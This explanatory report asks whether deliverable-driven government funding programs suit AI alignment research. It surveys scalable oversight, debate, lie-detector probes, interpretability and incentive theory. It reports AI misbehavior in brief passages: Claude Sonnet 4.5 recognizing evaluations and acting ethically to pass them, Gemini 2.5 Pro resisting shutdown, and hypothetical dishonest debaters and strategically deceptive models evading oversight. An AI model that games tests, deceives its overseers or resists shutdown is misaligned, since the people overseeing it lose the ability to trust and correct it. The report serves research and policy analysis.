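# Can deliverable-driven government programs produce useful alignment research?

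## What these programs demand and what alignment research produces

AI alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. AI companies, charities and governments fund it. Some of the government funding comes through deliverable-driven programs, which set outputs and dates in advance and tie money or continuation to them. These programs typically pay for prototypes, partners and demonstrations, and they often give a funded team one to three years to finish its work, a span called the period of performance.

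That structure may suit alignment badly, because much of the field's value may lie in understanding that yields no tool for years. It may also help, since a deadline and a user waiting for the result can keep a project from drifting. The fit depends largely on what alignment researchers produce and what the programs require of them.

### Honest answers from a more capable system

Suppose a software company asks an AI system for a large change to its code. The system returns several thousand lines with an assurance that they are safe to run. The engineer in charge could not have written the change herself and has no time to trace it line by line, so she has to decide whether to believe the assurance.

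Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give two definitions in use. One, from 2016, concerns aligning a model in training with limited human supervision. The other, from 2022, concerns supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that oversight stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

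Training can reward honest answers only if somebody can recognize them. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano argue that when nobody has the correct answer to compare against, any system of rewards is likely to favor whatever sounds plausible to the supervisor. They regard the problem as central to alignment because, if a model recommends a dangerous plan and can predict the consequences, a supervisor who learns of the prediction can reject the plan and train the model away from such plans.

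Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it produces its outputs, offers another route. Researchers have built "probes", simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether its statement is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 answers from three models, which answered sometimes in their usual voice and sometimes as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or another character with false beliefs. Many of the probes missed the role-played falsehoods. The team then built three further tests in which something that normally accompanies truth accompanied falsehood instead. In one, the instructions called for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer to 7+6 came in round brackets and a wrong answer came in square ones. A probe that has learned to detect obedience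 instead of truth would label the wrong answer true. All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe the team built passed all three, but they still judge current lie detectors "far from reliable".

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception, because a system can mislead with true statements by choosing which evidence to show and how to frame it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines this problem. Because of this problem, the engineer still has no dependable way to answer her question in late 2026.

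### Understanding, methods and tools

Work on this problem yields understanding, methods and deployable tools, and the three reach users at very different speeds.

Foundational research is work whose main product is understanding, such as a theory, a definition, a proof or an explained mechanism. A good example comes from "debate", a 2018 scheme in which two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge. In the engineer's case, a second system would review the code and claim that some function returns a wrong value. The system that wrote the code would defend it by tracing the function step by step. The argument would narrow until it depended on one small fact that the engineer could look up without understanding the rest, such as which version of a library the company runs.

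An early proof showed that a judge with modest computing power could in principle use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. But the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

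Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing the rules of debate and proving a theorem about the new rules. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, only assigns each of them a probability. The prover must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden an error too deep for either side to find, it cannot identify a wrong probability, so it cannot exploit the estimator's uncertainty. Under the theorem's assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using comparable computation.

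An honest prover can also win if it finds a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. The rules reject correct arguments that are unstable. Three members of the team found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. Researchers can use the theorem to see under what conditions an honest prover can win and where to look for cases in which it cannot, but it is not software that anyone can install.

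A method is a procedure that others can repeat, with evidence about when it works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests one in which a strong model proposes solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges. The baseline was "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two, on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. It helped where the critic was clearly better than the judge at classifying answers and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Rebuttals added nothing, so a single independent critique gave most of the gain without further rounds.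 The team acknowledges that five pairings are few. A program could check every answer in the experiment, so harder cases, such as judging the design of a scientific study, remain untested.

Translational research turns existing findings into something people can use, and it is the usual source of deployable tools. One example is Petri, a free toolbox for testing language models that the AI developer Anthropic launched in October 2025. An "auditor" model simulates scenarios that might bring out deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts. Models can often tell from artificial details that they are in a test, and the scores are only as good as the judge model's reading of the transcripts, but Petri still went into use almost at once. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute,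 a government body that tests AI models, made it a major part of its checks on whether models tend to sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

Debate has progressed far more slowly. In the eight years since it was first proposed, researchers have revised the theory several times to fix flaws, and experiments have shown gains under some conditions. But Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of scalable oversight protocol in production.

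### The Convergence Accelerator

The Convergence Accelerator, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in 2019, is one of the clearest examples of a deliverable-driven program because its rules specified what each team had to deliver and when. It was a convergence program, meaning that it required teams from several disciplines and sectors to build a solution to a named problem together. None of the thirteen topics NSF chose for the 2019 to 2023 cohorts was alignment. NSF now lists the program among those that are inactive or no longer make new awards.

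NSF began by asking the research community for ideas and paying for workshops on the promising ones. According to NSF's *Convergence Accelerator Program Model*, a topic had to be broad in technical scope, matter to society at scale, suit a multidisciplinary approach and build on foundational research. The last condition matters a good deal for alignment, because NSF designed the program to put foundational research into practice and assumed that this research already existed.

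Phase 1 then paid each team up to $750,000 over nine months for a plan and a rough prototype. Teams also took a course in interviewing users, working across disciplines and pitching. They then gave a formal pitch and submitted a written proposal. The winners entered Phase 2, worth up to $5 million over 24 months, and had to finish with a working prototype and a plan to continue without NSF money.

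The NSF (2022) rules for that year's cohort bound teams to a tight schedule. Applicants had to name at least one deliverable in a letter of intent before they submitted a full proposal. Phase 1 proposals had to include partners from outside universities. NSF planned for 36 to 48 teams in Phase 1 but only four or five in Phase 2 on each of three topics, so more than half would end after the Phase 1 pitch. Phase 2 contained a stage gate, a scheduled decision on whether a project receives its next round of money. NSF funded the first twelve months, a panel reviewed progress against the agreed milestones, and only teams with significant progress received a second year. NSF ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances. It also expected proposals to show a "high probability of successful deliverables" within the 24 months, which is hard to promise when the work addresses an open scientific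 question.

For the following cohort, NSF (2023) extended Phase 2 to 36 months but kept the funding at $5 million and the review after the first year.

The 2022 rules allowed deliverables to be data, processes, protocols or standards as well as hardware or software, so an oversight procedure like the one Elasky and colleagues tested could have qualified. A theorem alone would have been less likely to qualify, because a team had to explain how society would benefit from what it finished by the end of Phase 2. Douglas Maughan, who headed the program, asked applicants what they could deliver to the American people in three years. In his slides, *Accelerating Convergent Solutions for Societal Impact* (Maughan, 2022), he warned that the "same old proposals" would not work.

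The Accelerator's push toward a product came from its own rules, since convergence research does not by itself require a prototype. NSF defines such research by two features: a specific, compelling problem, which may arise from a deep scientific question, and deep integration across disciplines. A separate NSF program, *Growing Convergence Research*, applies the same definition to work on new paradigms and discovery.

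### Other ways to pay for research

The ARPA model is named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, which the US Defense Department set up in 1958. Program managers serve limited terms and run the funding. They choose a technical goal, pick teams, and can stop or redirect them. Many such programs also line up a transition partner, which is an agency, company, or other body expected to adopt the output.

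In an ordinary investigator-led grant, by contrast, a researcher proposes the question and other scientists judge the proposal. The table shows typical figures for these two designs, and individual programs differ from them.

| | Convergence Accelerator | ARPA model | Investigator-led grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the problem | NSF, after community proposals and workshops | A program manager | The researcher, subject to peer review |
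| How long a team has | 9 months, then 24 (36 for the 2023 cohort) | About three to five years, in phases | About three to five years |
| What is due | A rough prototype and a pitch, then a working prototype and a plan for life after NSF | Results against technical targets | Progress reports and, by custom, publications |
| Who can stop the work | NSF, at the pitch and at the 12-month review | The program manager, often between scheduled reviews too | The funder, though it rarely does so over disappointing results |

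For alignment, the important difference is what happens when a team discovers its plan rests on a mistake. The holder of an investigator-led grant can usually change direction without asking anyone, though nobody is obliged to check whether the new direction leads anywhere. An ARPA program manager can move the whole team onto the new problem or close the project, so much depends on that person's judgment. A Convergence Accelerator team had milestones agreed in advance, outside partners expecting a product, and a review at twelve months.

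### What counts as useful

A prototype that arrives on the agreed date and that nobody picks up has satisfied a contract without helping anyone align an AI system. A fair comparison of funding designs therefore needs a standard that does not depend on what the funder ordered. A result counts as useful if it passes at least one of these tests:

- Later alignment work builds on it.
- A developer or evaluator applies it to current models.
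- It changes informed opinion about whether an approach works.

Petri meets only the application criterion. The obfuscated arguments problem meets the other two, although it was a negative result with no remedy. Barnes and Christiano wrote that their earlier hope for debate had been "overly optimistic", and Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed their rules to work around the flaw. Negative results can be as valuable as working tools, especially since several of the field's leading ideas may turn out not to work.

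Each test can mislead. A small group of researchers can keep building on one another's results without getting closer to a safe system. A developer can adopt a tool that measures the wrong thing, as the eight lie detectors show could easily happen. Changes of opinion are hard to observe from outside, and the best evidence is named people saying what they used to believe and why they stopped. The tests also don't show who deserves the credit, so an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the program.

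The tests overlap only partly with NSF's own idea of success. NSF's *Convergence Accelerator* lists open-source tools and integration into existing systems as examples of results, and these come close to the test of application. It also lists new markets and follow-on investment, which a project could achieve without teaching anyone anything about alignment. NSF's newer Tech Accelerators put more emphasis on commercial results, with intended outcomes that include licensing agreements, startups and customer adoption, according to the trade outlet GovCIO Media.

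If Barnes and Christiano had worked under the Accelerator's 2022 rules, they would have promised a procedure that lets an ordinary person catch a dishonest expert, and lined up partners to use it. After twelve months, they would have told the panel that a dishonest debater could often defeat the procedure and that they had no fix. The deadline and the waiting users might have exposed that flaw sooner, or they might have given the team a reason to build a demonstration in which it never appeared.

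## Do alignment problems need understanding before tools? What researchers argue

Some alignment researchers think the field must understand AI systems much better before it can build lasting safety tools. Others think the field learns fastest by experimenting on today's models. Both camps can cite the same episode from 2025.

When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate of misaligned behavior then rose to roughly 8%. Steering removed only part of the awareness, so the true rate may be different.

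Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a success for practical work, since a test stopped working and interpretability researchers fixed it with a simple method. A researcher who puts theory first would worry about the 0% result, because a more capable model had made a standard test useless and the people running it were surprised.

### The case for starting with theory

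In most fields, people find out that a tool is bad by using it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, explain why alignment researchers often can't. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as scores on honesty tests, and judge how much they can infer from the scores about the system they care about. Experts can get such judgments wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, and physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. In alignment, an overconfident verdict on an AI system could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone notices the error.

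Pieces of evidence can also share a flaw. If ten teams each reported that a model is honest, but all ten assumed the model couldn't tell it was being tested, their agreement would be weak evidence that it is. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared flaws can make a safety assessment badly wrong even when every study behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty.

These problems make a passed test weak evidence about stronger systems. They don't show that theory would do better, because someone still has to judge whether a theory's assumptions fit the real system.

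The British government has accepted enough of the argument to fund theory. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on future ones. Its research agenda, *Our priority research areas*, covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The agenda divides these problems into questions for separate disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical.

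Several branches of theory could contribute. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory among the topics of the institute's Alignment Project, and the UK government's *The Alignment Project* adds learning theory and information theory. The debate theorems come from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Game theory can help establish whether honesty is a winning strategy for the debaters. Learning theory concerns what a system learns from its training data and how far that extends to new cases, which is close to the question the Sonnet 4.5 tests failed to answer.

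OpenAI supports this research partly as insurance. If the dominant methods don't scale, the field will need foundational and conceptual work from outside the large companies, and that work will be most valuable if it doesn't rely on the companies' assumptions. Someone who expects current methods to keep working can accept this reasoning and still want to spend only a little on theory.

Geoffrey Irving helped propose debate as an alignment method in 2018 and later became chief scientist at UK AISI. In June 2026, he and a group that included the mathematician Daniel Murfet launched Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. They describe most alignment methods at AI companies as reactive. These methods work, they argue, but nobody can say in a principled way whether or when they will fail. Resolution wants what it calls "a priori confidence", which means having good reasons, before anyone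 trains a superintelligent system, to expect that alignment seen in controlled settings will carry over to uncontrolled ones.

Some of those reasons might come from a better science of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Murfet works on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how such networks learn and generalize. The founders think the theory might show when during training an intervention has the most effect, and that scalable oversight would help decide what the intervention should be.

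Other reasons might come from an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure makes the chance of unsafe behavior tolerably low if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks either. It plans to prove them under assumptions about training, then push real training closer to those assumptions.

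The founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and that all of their bets could fail. They also plan to run experiments from the start, since even a formal proof about a simplified theory leaves doubts that testing could reduce. For example, a proof might show that honesty is the best strategy in a debate, but the result is useless if training in practice never leads the debaters to that strategy. So Irving's position differs from the simple view that understanding must come before tools.

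In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving backed the plan with $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional base funding and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. None of the announced conditions requires a theorem or a prototype by a given date. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026).

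The grant shows that one well-informed funder thinks alignment theory is worth betting on, but the theory's practical value is still largely unproven. Resolution acknowledges that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models.

### The 2025 argument over interpretability

A strong recent argument for near-term work came from a team that had tried to build understanding first. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out their internal computation in terms a person can follow. In late 2025 the team announced that it had given up that goal for what it called pragmatic interpretability. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for tying research to tasks with objective results on current models.

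The team starts with a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help the arrival of very capable AI go well, such as telling whether a model that appears to resist shutdown is misaligned. Researchers then choose a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that should track progress toward the larger goal. They try the simplest methods first. When the team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, it read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. A clearer prompt ended the resistance, and the team never needed its more elaborate tools.

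The team had reached this view after a disappointing year. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a concept people recognize. They improved how accurately the features reconstructed the original activity, but couldn't tell whether a slightly better score meant the method was leading to understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that they learned far more once they tested the method on specific tasks. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built on the features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The team cut back the work, but still considers sparse autoencoders a good way to discover things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal.

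DeepMind's experience is good evidence that concrete tests can save researchers from wasting years, but weaker evidence for the deliverables in a government contract. Nanda's team aims for a useful signal within two weeks and expects its members to replace a proxy task when it stops tracking the real goal. The Convergence Accelerator's agreed milestones left less room for such changes. The team's experience supports frequent testing, but gives some reason to distrust targets that nobody can revise.

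The team also admits that a proxy can mislead. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". That detector would score perfectly on a benchmark made of those admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed in a similar way.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of understanding a model's mechanisms. He compares testing a model from the outside to adding print statements to a faulty program and guessing at the fault from the output. Understanding the mechanism is like using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to look very different from current ones, and knowing why a method works gives researchers a better chance of predicting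 when it will stop working.

Gao agrees that researchers need feedback, and he thinks full reverse-engineering already provides it. Researchers can delete everything outside the part of a network that they believe explains a behavior, then check whether the behavior survives. In 2022, one explanation of a simple behavior needed more than two dozen attention heads, components that each contain 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new, small models to be easy to interpret, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Gao also reports that all existing techniques score exactly zero on the strictest measures available.

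One commenter replied that full understanding may be impossible because AI models contain more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Even one reliable answer might require proving that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The Stanford researcher Chris Potts is more hopeful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he points out that people built these networks, which are closed and deterministic, and that biologists keep studying systems that should be harder to understand.

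Another objection was to asking in advance what research is for. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. The team concedes in its post that undirected work may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much the field needs. But they think interpretability already has too much, because many researchers find undirected work the most appealing. Much of this dispute is therefore about how much of each kind of work to do, and a funder could reasonably support both.

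Supporting both tools and understanding may be difficult. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when a field tries to keep measures of both successful intervention and understanding, the first displace the second. If so, a funder that pays for interventions can't count on getting understanding as a by-product.

The Sonnet 4.5 work, the best-known success of pragmatic interpretability, makes the division even less clear. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the Anthropic team behind it usually starts with an interesting question or a strange behavior and follows its curiosity until it understands what is going on. The team finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. A contract that required a demonstration at the end could accommodate this approach, but one that fixed the method and milestones at the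 start probably could not.

### Judging work that nobody can test yet

A funder that pays for understanding has to judge whether the work produced any. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it and shows that some kinds are harder to judge than others.

Work is easiest to judge when it can be measured with a number, such as how often a model cheats on a task. The next easiest is what Carlsmith calls normal science, where researchers can test ideas with experiments. He includes mathematics because people have strong, long-established ways of checking a proof. He also includes a good deal of alignment research, such as studies of how models behave after unusual training and attempts to find a hidden goal that other researchers planted in a model.

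Conceptual research is especially hard to evaluate because nobody can run an experiment or check a proof before they have to judge it. They can only think about the work and argue. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include attempts to define agency and analyses of how training might produce a deceptive system. People have a poor record of settling such questions, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good.

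"Theory" is too broad a term for funders because it covers both theorems and definitions. A program manager who receives a theorem can ask mathematicians to check it. A new definition of honesty is much harder to accept or reject, even though the theorem may be worthless without a good definition. Researchers can deliver a definition by the deadline without anyone knowing whether it is any good.

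Some conceptual work later becomes empirical. Carlsmith counts the original 2018 debate proposal as conceptual, but two years later Barnes and Christiano reported the obfuscated arguments problem. A panel scoring the idea in its first year would have had much less evidence to judge it by.

Funders can also judge the process that produced an output, which Carlsmith distinguishes from judging the output itself. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still check its authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it. A funder could likewise look at a team's past work and how it answers its critics. Ordinary peer review relies heavily on this kind of evidence, which can favor established researchers over newcomers with better ideas. Milestone reviews can use it too, if the rules let reviewers continue a project because the team is learning, even if it missed a deliverable.

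This will become harder as AI systems do more of the research. People can often tell when a colleague is honestly trying to get something right, but they have less reason to assume that an AI is. According to Bowkis and colleagues, training an AI on human approval also leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. They compare the people who will oversee automated alignment research to a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant. If they are right that these overseers could easily be fooled, program officers who receive AI-written reports face a similar problem.

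How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work alignment needs. Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that an earlier goal, AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, mainly requires more of the experimental work already under way. Those systems could then help with the remaining work. On that view, experiments should come first and much of the conceptual work later, which suits short programs fairly well.

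Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the order is so convenient, because even the early, experimental stage depends on judgments about what the results mean for a stronger model. The main question is whether further experiments would expose a mistaken judgment before anyone relied on it.

### What a short timetable favors

The most common reason for preferring work that produces results quickly is that very capable AI may arrive soon. Resolution thinks superintelligence could come within a few years and speaks of having two or three years to affect how companies train their models. A five-year grant awarded in late 2026 would end in late 2031. The DeepMind team also cites short timelines as a reason to work on tasks that today's models make possible.

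Slow administration can also delay the start of research, even when a program sets short deadlines for researchers. Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks, while Convergence Accelerator teams spent nine months qualifying to build a full prototype.

But a short timetable doesn't automatically favor tools. A prototype built for current models may be out of date by the time a two-year project ends, while an explanation of why a method works might still apply. A tool for running tests, such as Petri, may stay useful longer if its developers keep adding to it.

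Theoretical research may also be getting faster. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In early November a research system running a non-public Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones, on the third day of its run. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

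The second result matters more here because it is in theoretical computer science, which also produced the debate theorems. Some alignment questions already have the exact form that such systems need. Resolution's founders note that work on "heuristic arguments", which tries to estimate what a model knows or how likely it is to do something rare, has produced a series of conjectures in complexity theory. People or AI systems with no background in alignment could work on them.

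Both conjectures had exact statements before an AI system attempted them, but many other alignment questions don't. For instance, nobody has an agreed mathematical definition of what it means for a model to pursue what its users intend. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe the danger people are worried about. The prover-estimator theorem, for example, rested at first on a faulty definition of a stable argument. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems don't yet have the judgment of the best human researchers.

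AI is speeding up experimental work as well. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents had found ways to reduce measurable alignment failures. For one of these failures, deception, the agents' best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. So automation helps wherever a proof or a score can distinguish progress from error, and conceptual work becomes a larger share of what remains. A two-year program could now reasonably request a proof of an alignment conjecture that someone has already written down, but promising to find the right conjecture by a fixed date would be much riskier.

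### What surveys of experts found

The most detailed survey of priorities comes close to addressing what a deliverable-driven program could buy. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security between December 2024 and March 2025. Only 53 (about 10%) took part, rating the areas they knew on a scale from 1 to 5.

Respondents judged importance by whether solving an area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They judged tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". The team ranked the 76 areas with enough answers by multiplying their average importance and tractability scores.

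| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 8 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
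| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Embedded agency (theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 7 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 68 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 3 |

Practical evaluation ranked highest and traditional machine learning theory ranked lowest. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their two-year horizon puts slower research at a disadvantage. That could explain the rankings of debate and eliciting latent knowledge, which respondents considered important but less likely to advance within two years. It doesn't explain the low rank of deep learning theory, because respondents also gave it a low score for importance, and that question had no deadline. But only three people rated deep learning theory, so a single high rating could have changed the result.

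Respondents also rated some research aimed at understanding highly. The study of how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, and "mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning" received the highest possible score for importance, though again only three people rated the importance of each. Views on interpretability split along the same lines as the argument later that year. Respondents largely agreed on the value of validating and applying interpretability methods, but their ratings of feature and circuit analysis, the close study of a network's parts, varied more than those of almost any other area.

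Short programs may also be poorly suited to some practical work, as well as to theory. In the survey, access control and interface hardening, a branch of practical security engineering, had the widest gap between importance (4.75) and tractability (2.75). The team suggests that this kind of work needs larger budgets and more years.

Older surveys give less detail. Experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about interpretability, governance research and tests of models' outward behavior. Relying too much on theoretical argument was among the mistakes they named most often, though they reached no consensus. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, who generally didn't believe that the field was on track to solve alignment or that its research agendas covered the range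 of plausible approaches well. All three surveys predate the AI-produced proofs of late 2026, which could raise experts' estimates of what theoretical research can achieve with $10 million and two years.

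## What incentive theory predicts about deadlines and deliverables

Researchers disagree about what the field needs, but a funder also has to know how teams will respond to its rules. Economists study such questions with models in which a principal (here, the funding program) pays an agent (the research team) for work that the agent knows more about. These simple models show which rules push a team toward low-risk projects and which assumptions that conclusion depends on.

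### Paying for the part of a job that shows

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Critics thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the narrow skills tested.

In the model, an agent divides effort between tasks. The principal can't see the effort, so it pays a fixed amount plus a rate for each unit of measured output. If there is only one task, the best rate falls as the measure gets noisier, because noise turns the agent's income into a gamble. If there is a second task that nobody can measure, the best rate changes even when the measure of the first task is perfect. It becomes:

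rate = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task. The agent drops d units of unmeasured effort for each extra unit of measured effort.

Suppose a funder values an extra hour on a demonstration at 1 and an extra hour on understanding at 1.5. If each added hour on the demonstration takes half an hour from understanding, the best reward rate for demonstrations is 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, or a quarter of their value. But building a demonstration might make understanding easier, so that each hour on it adds half an hour to understanding. The best rate would then be 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75.

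Much of the 2025 argument over interpretability was in effect about the sign of d, meaning whether work on measurable tasks helps or hinders understanding. Google DeepMind's team found that it learned more by working on concrete tasks, while *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that measures of successful intervention displace measures of understanding.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the project is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed amount and no bonus, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. For example, an oversight method that performs well in a demonstration is close to worthless if its builders never asked whether a more capable model could fool it. The proof assumes that effort moves freely between the tasks, so any bonus draws all of it to the measured one. It also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems true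 of most alignment researchers.

A principal who can split up the work can avoid this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one agent should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another should get the rest, with weak ones. A government could follow this advice by paying for testing tools by milestone and for theory through long grants. A convergence program instead puts scientists, engineers and users in one team under one set of milestones. Still, some alignment work may be hard to split. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, the same company's researchers had to study the model's internal activity to repair the test.

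### Why exploration needs room to fail

A team also chooses between known methods and untried ones. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models this choice over two periods, each ending in success or failure. The agent can use a known method, try a new one or shirk. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but success in the first period shows that it is better than the known one.

The following example adapts his model by making a success with the new idea worth more than one with the known method. The known method, such as adjusting an existing test for another AI model, succeeds with probability 0.5 in each period, and each success is worth 1. The new idea, such as an untried oversight procedure, succeeds with probability 0.2 at first, and each success is worth 2. After a first success its probability rises to 0.9, and after a failure the team returns to the known method.

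Over one period the known method is better:

- Known method: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- New idea: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

Over two periods the new idea is better, because the team can use what it learned:

- Known method: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0
- New idea: 0.4 + (0.2 × 0.9 × 2) + (0.8 × 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.4 = 1.16

A funder that cares about the total should therefore want the team to try the new idea. But suppose the funder pays one unit for each successful demonstration and drops every team that fails the first stage gate. A researcher who chooses the known method expects to earn 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 units. One who chooses the new idea expects 0.2 + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.38 units, about half as much, so researchers will avoid the new idea.

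The table compares this rule with some alternatives. "Informative" teams are those that have shown whether a new idea works, whatever the answer.

| Who continues after the gate | Payment | Known method | New idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful teams | 1 per success | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Successful teams | The value of each success | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Every team | 1 per success | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Successful or informative teams | 1 per success | 0.75 | 0.78 |
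| Successful or informative teams | 1 per success, plus 0.5 for an informative result | 0.75 | 1.28 |

Abolishing the gate isn't enough to make the new idea the better choice, because a researcher paid per success still earns more with the known method. Letting informative failures through makes the new idea slightly more attractive, since a team whose new idea fails can still earn from the known method. The expected payoff is then 0.2 + (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.78. Paying for the information as well makes the new idea clearly better. Paying each success at its true value makes it barely better, and requires the funder to know that value at the time.

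A new idea is also easier to justify in a longer program. In Manso's own version, every success is worth the same. With two periods and the other numbers unchanged, the new idea would need about a 0.36 probability of success in the first period to be worth trying. With five periods, 0.2 would be just enough, since trying the new idea would give an expected 2.52 successes, against 2.5 for the known method.

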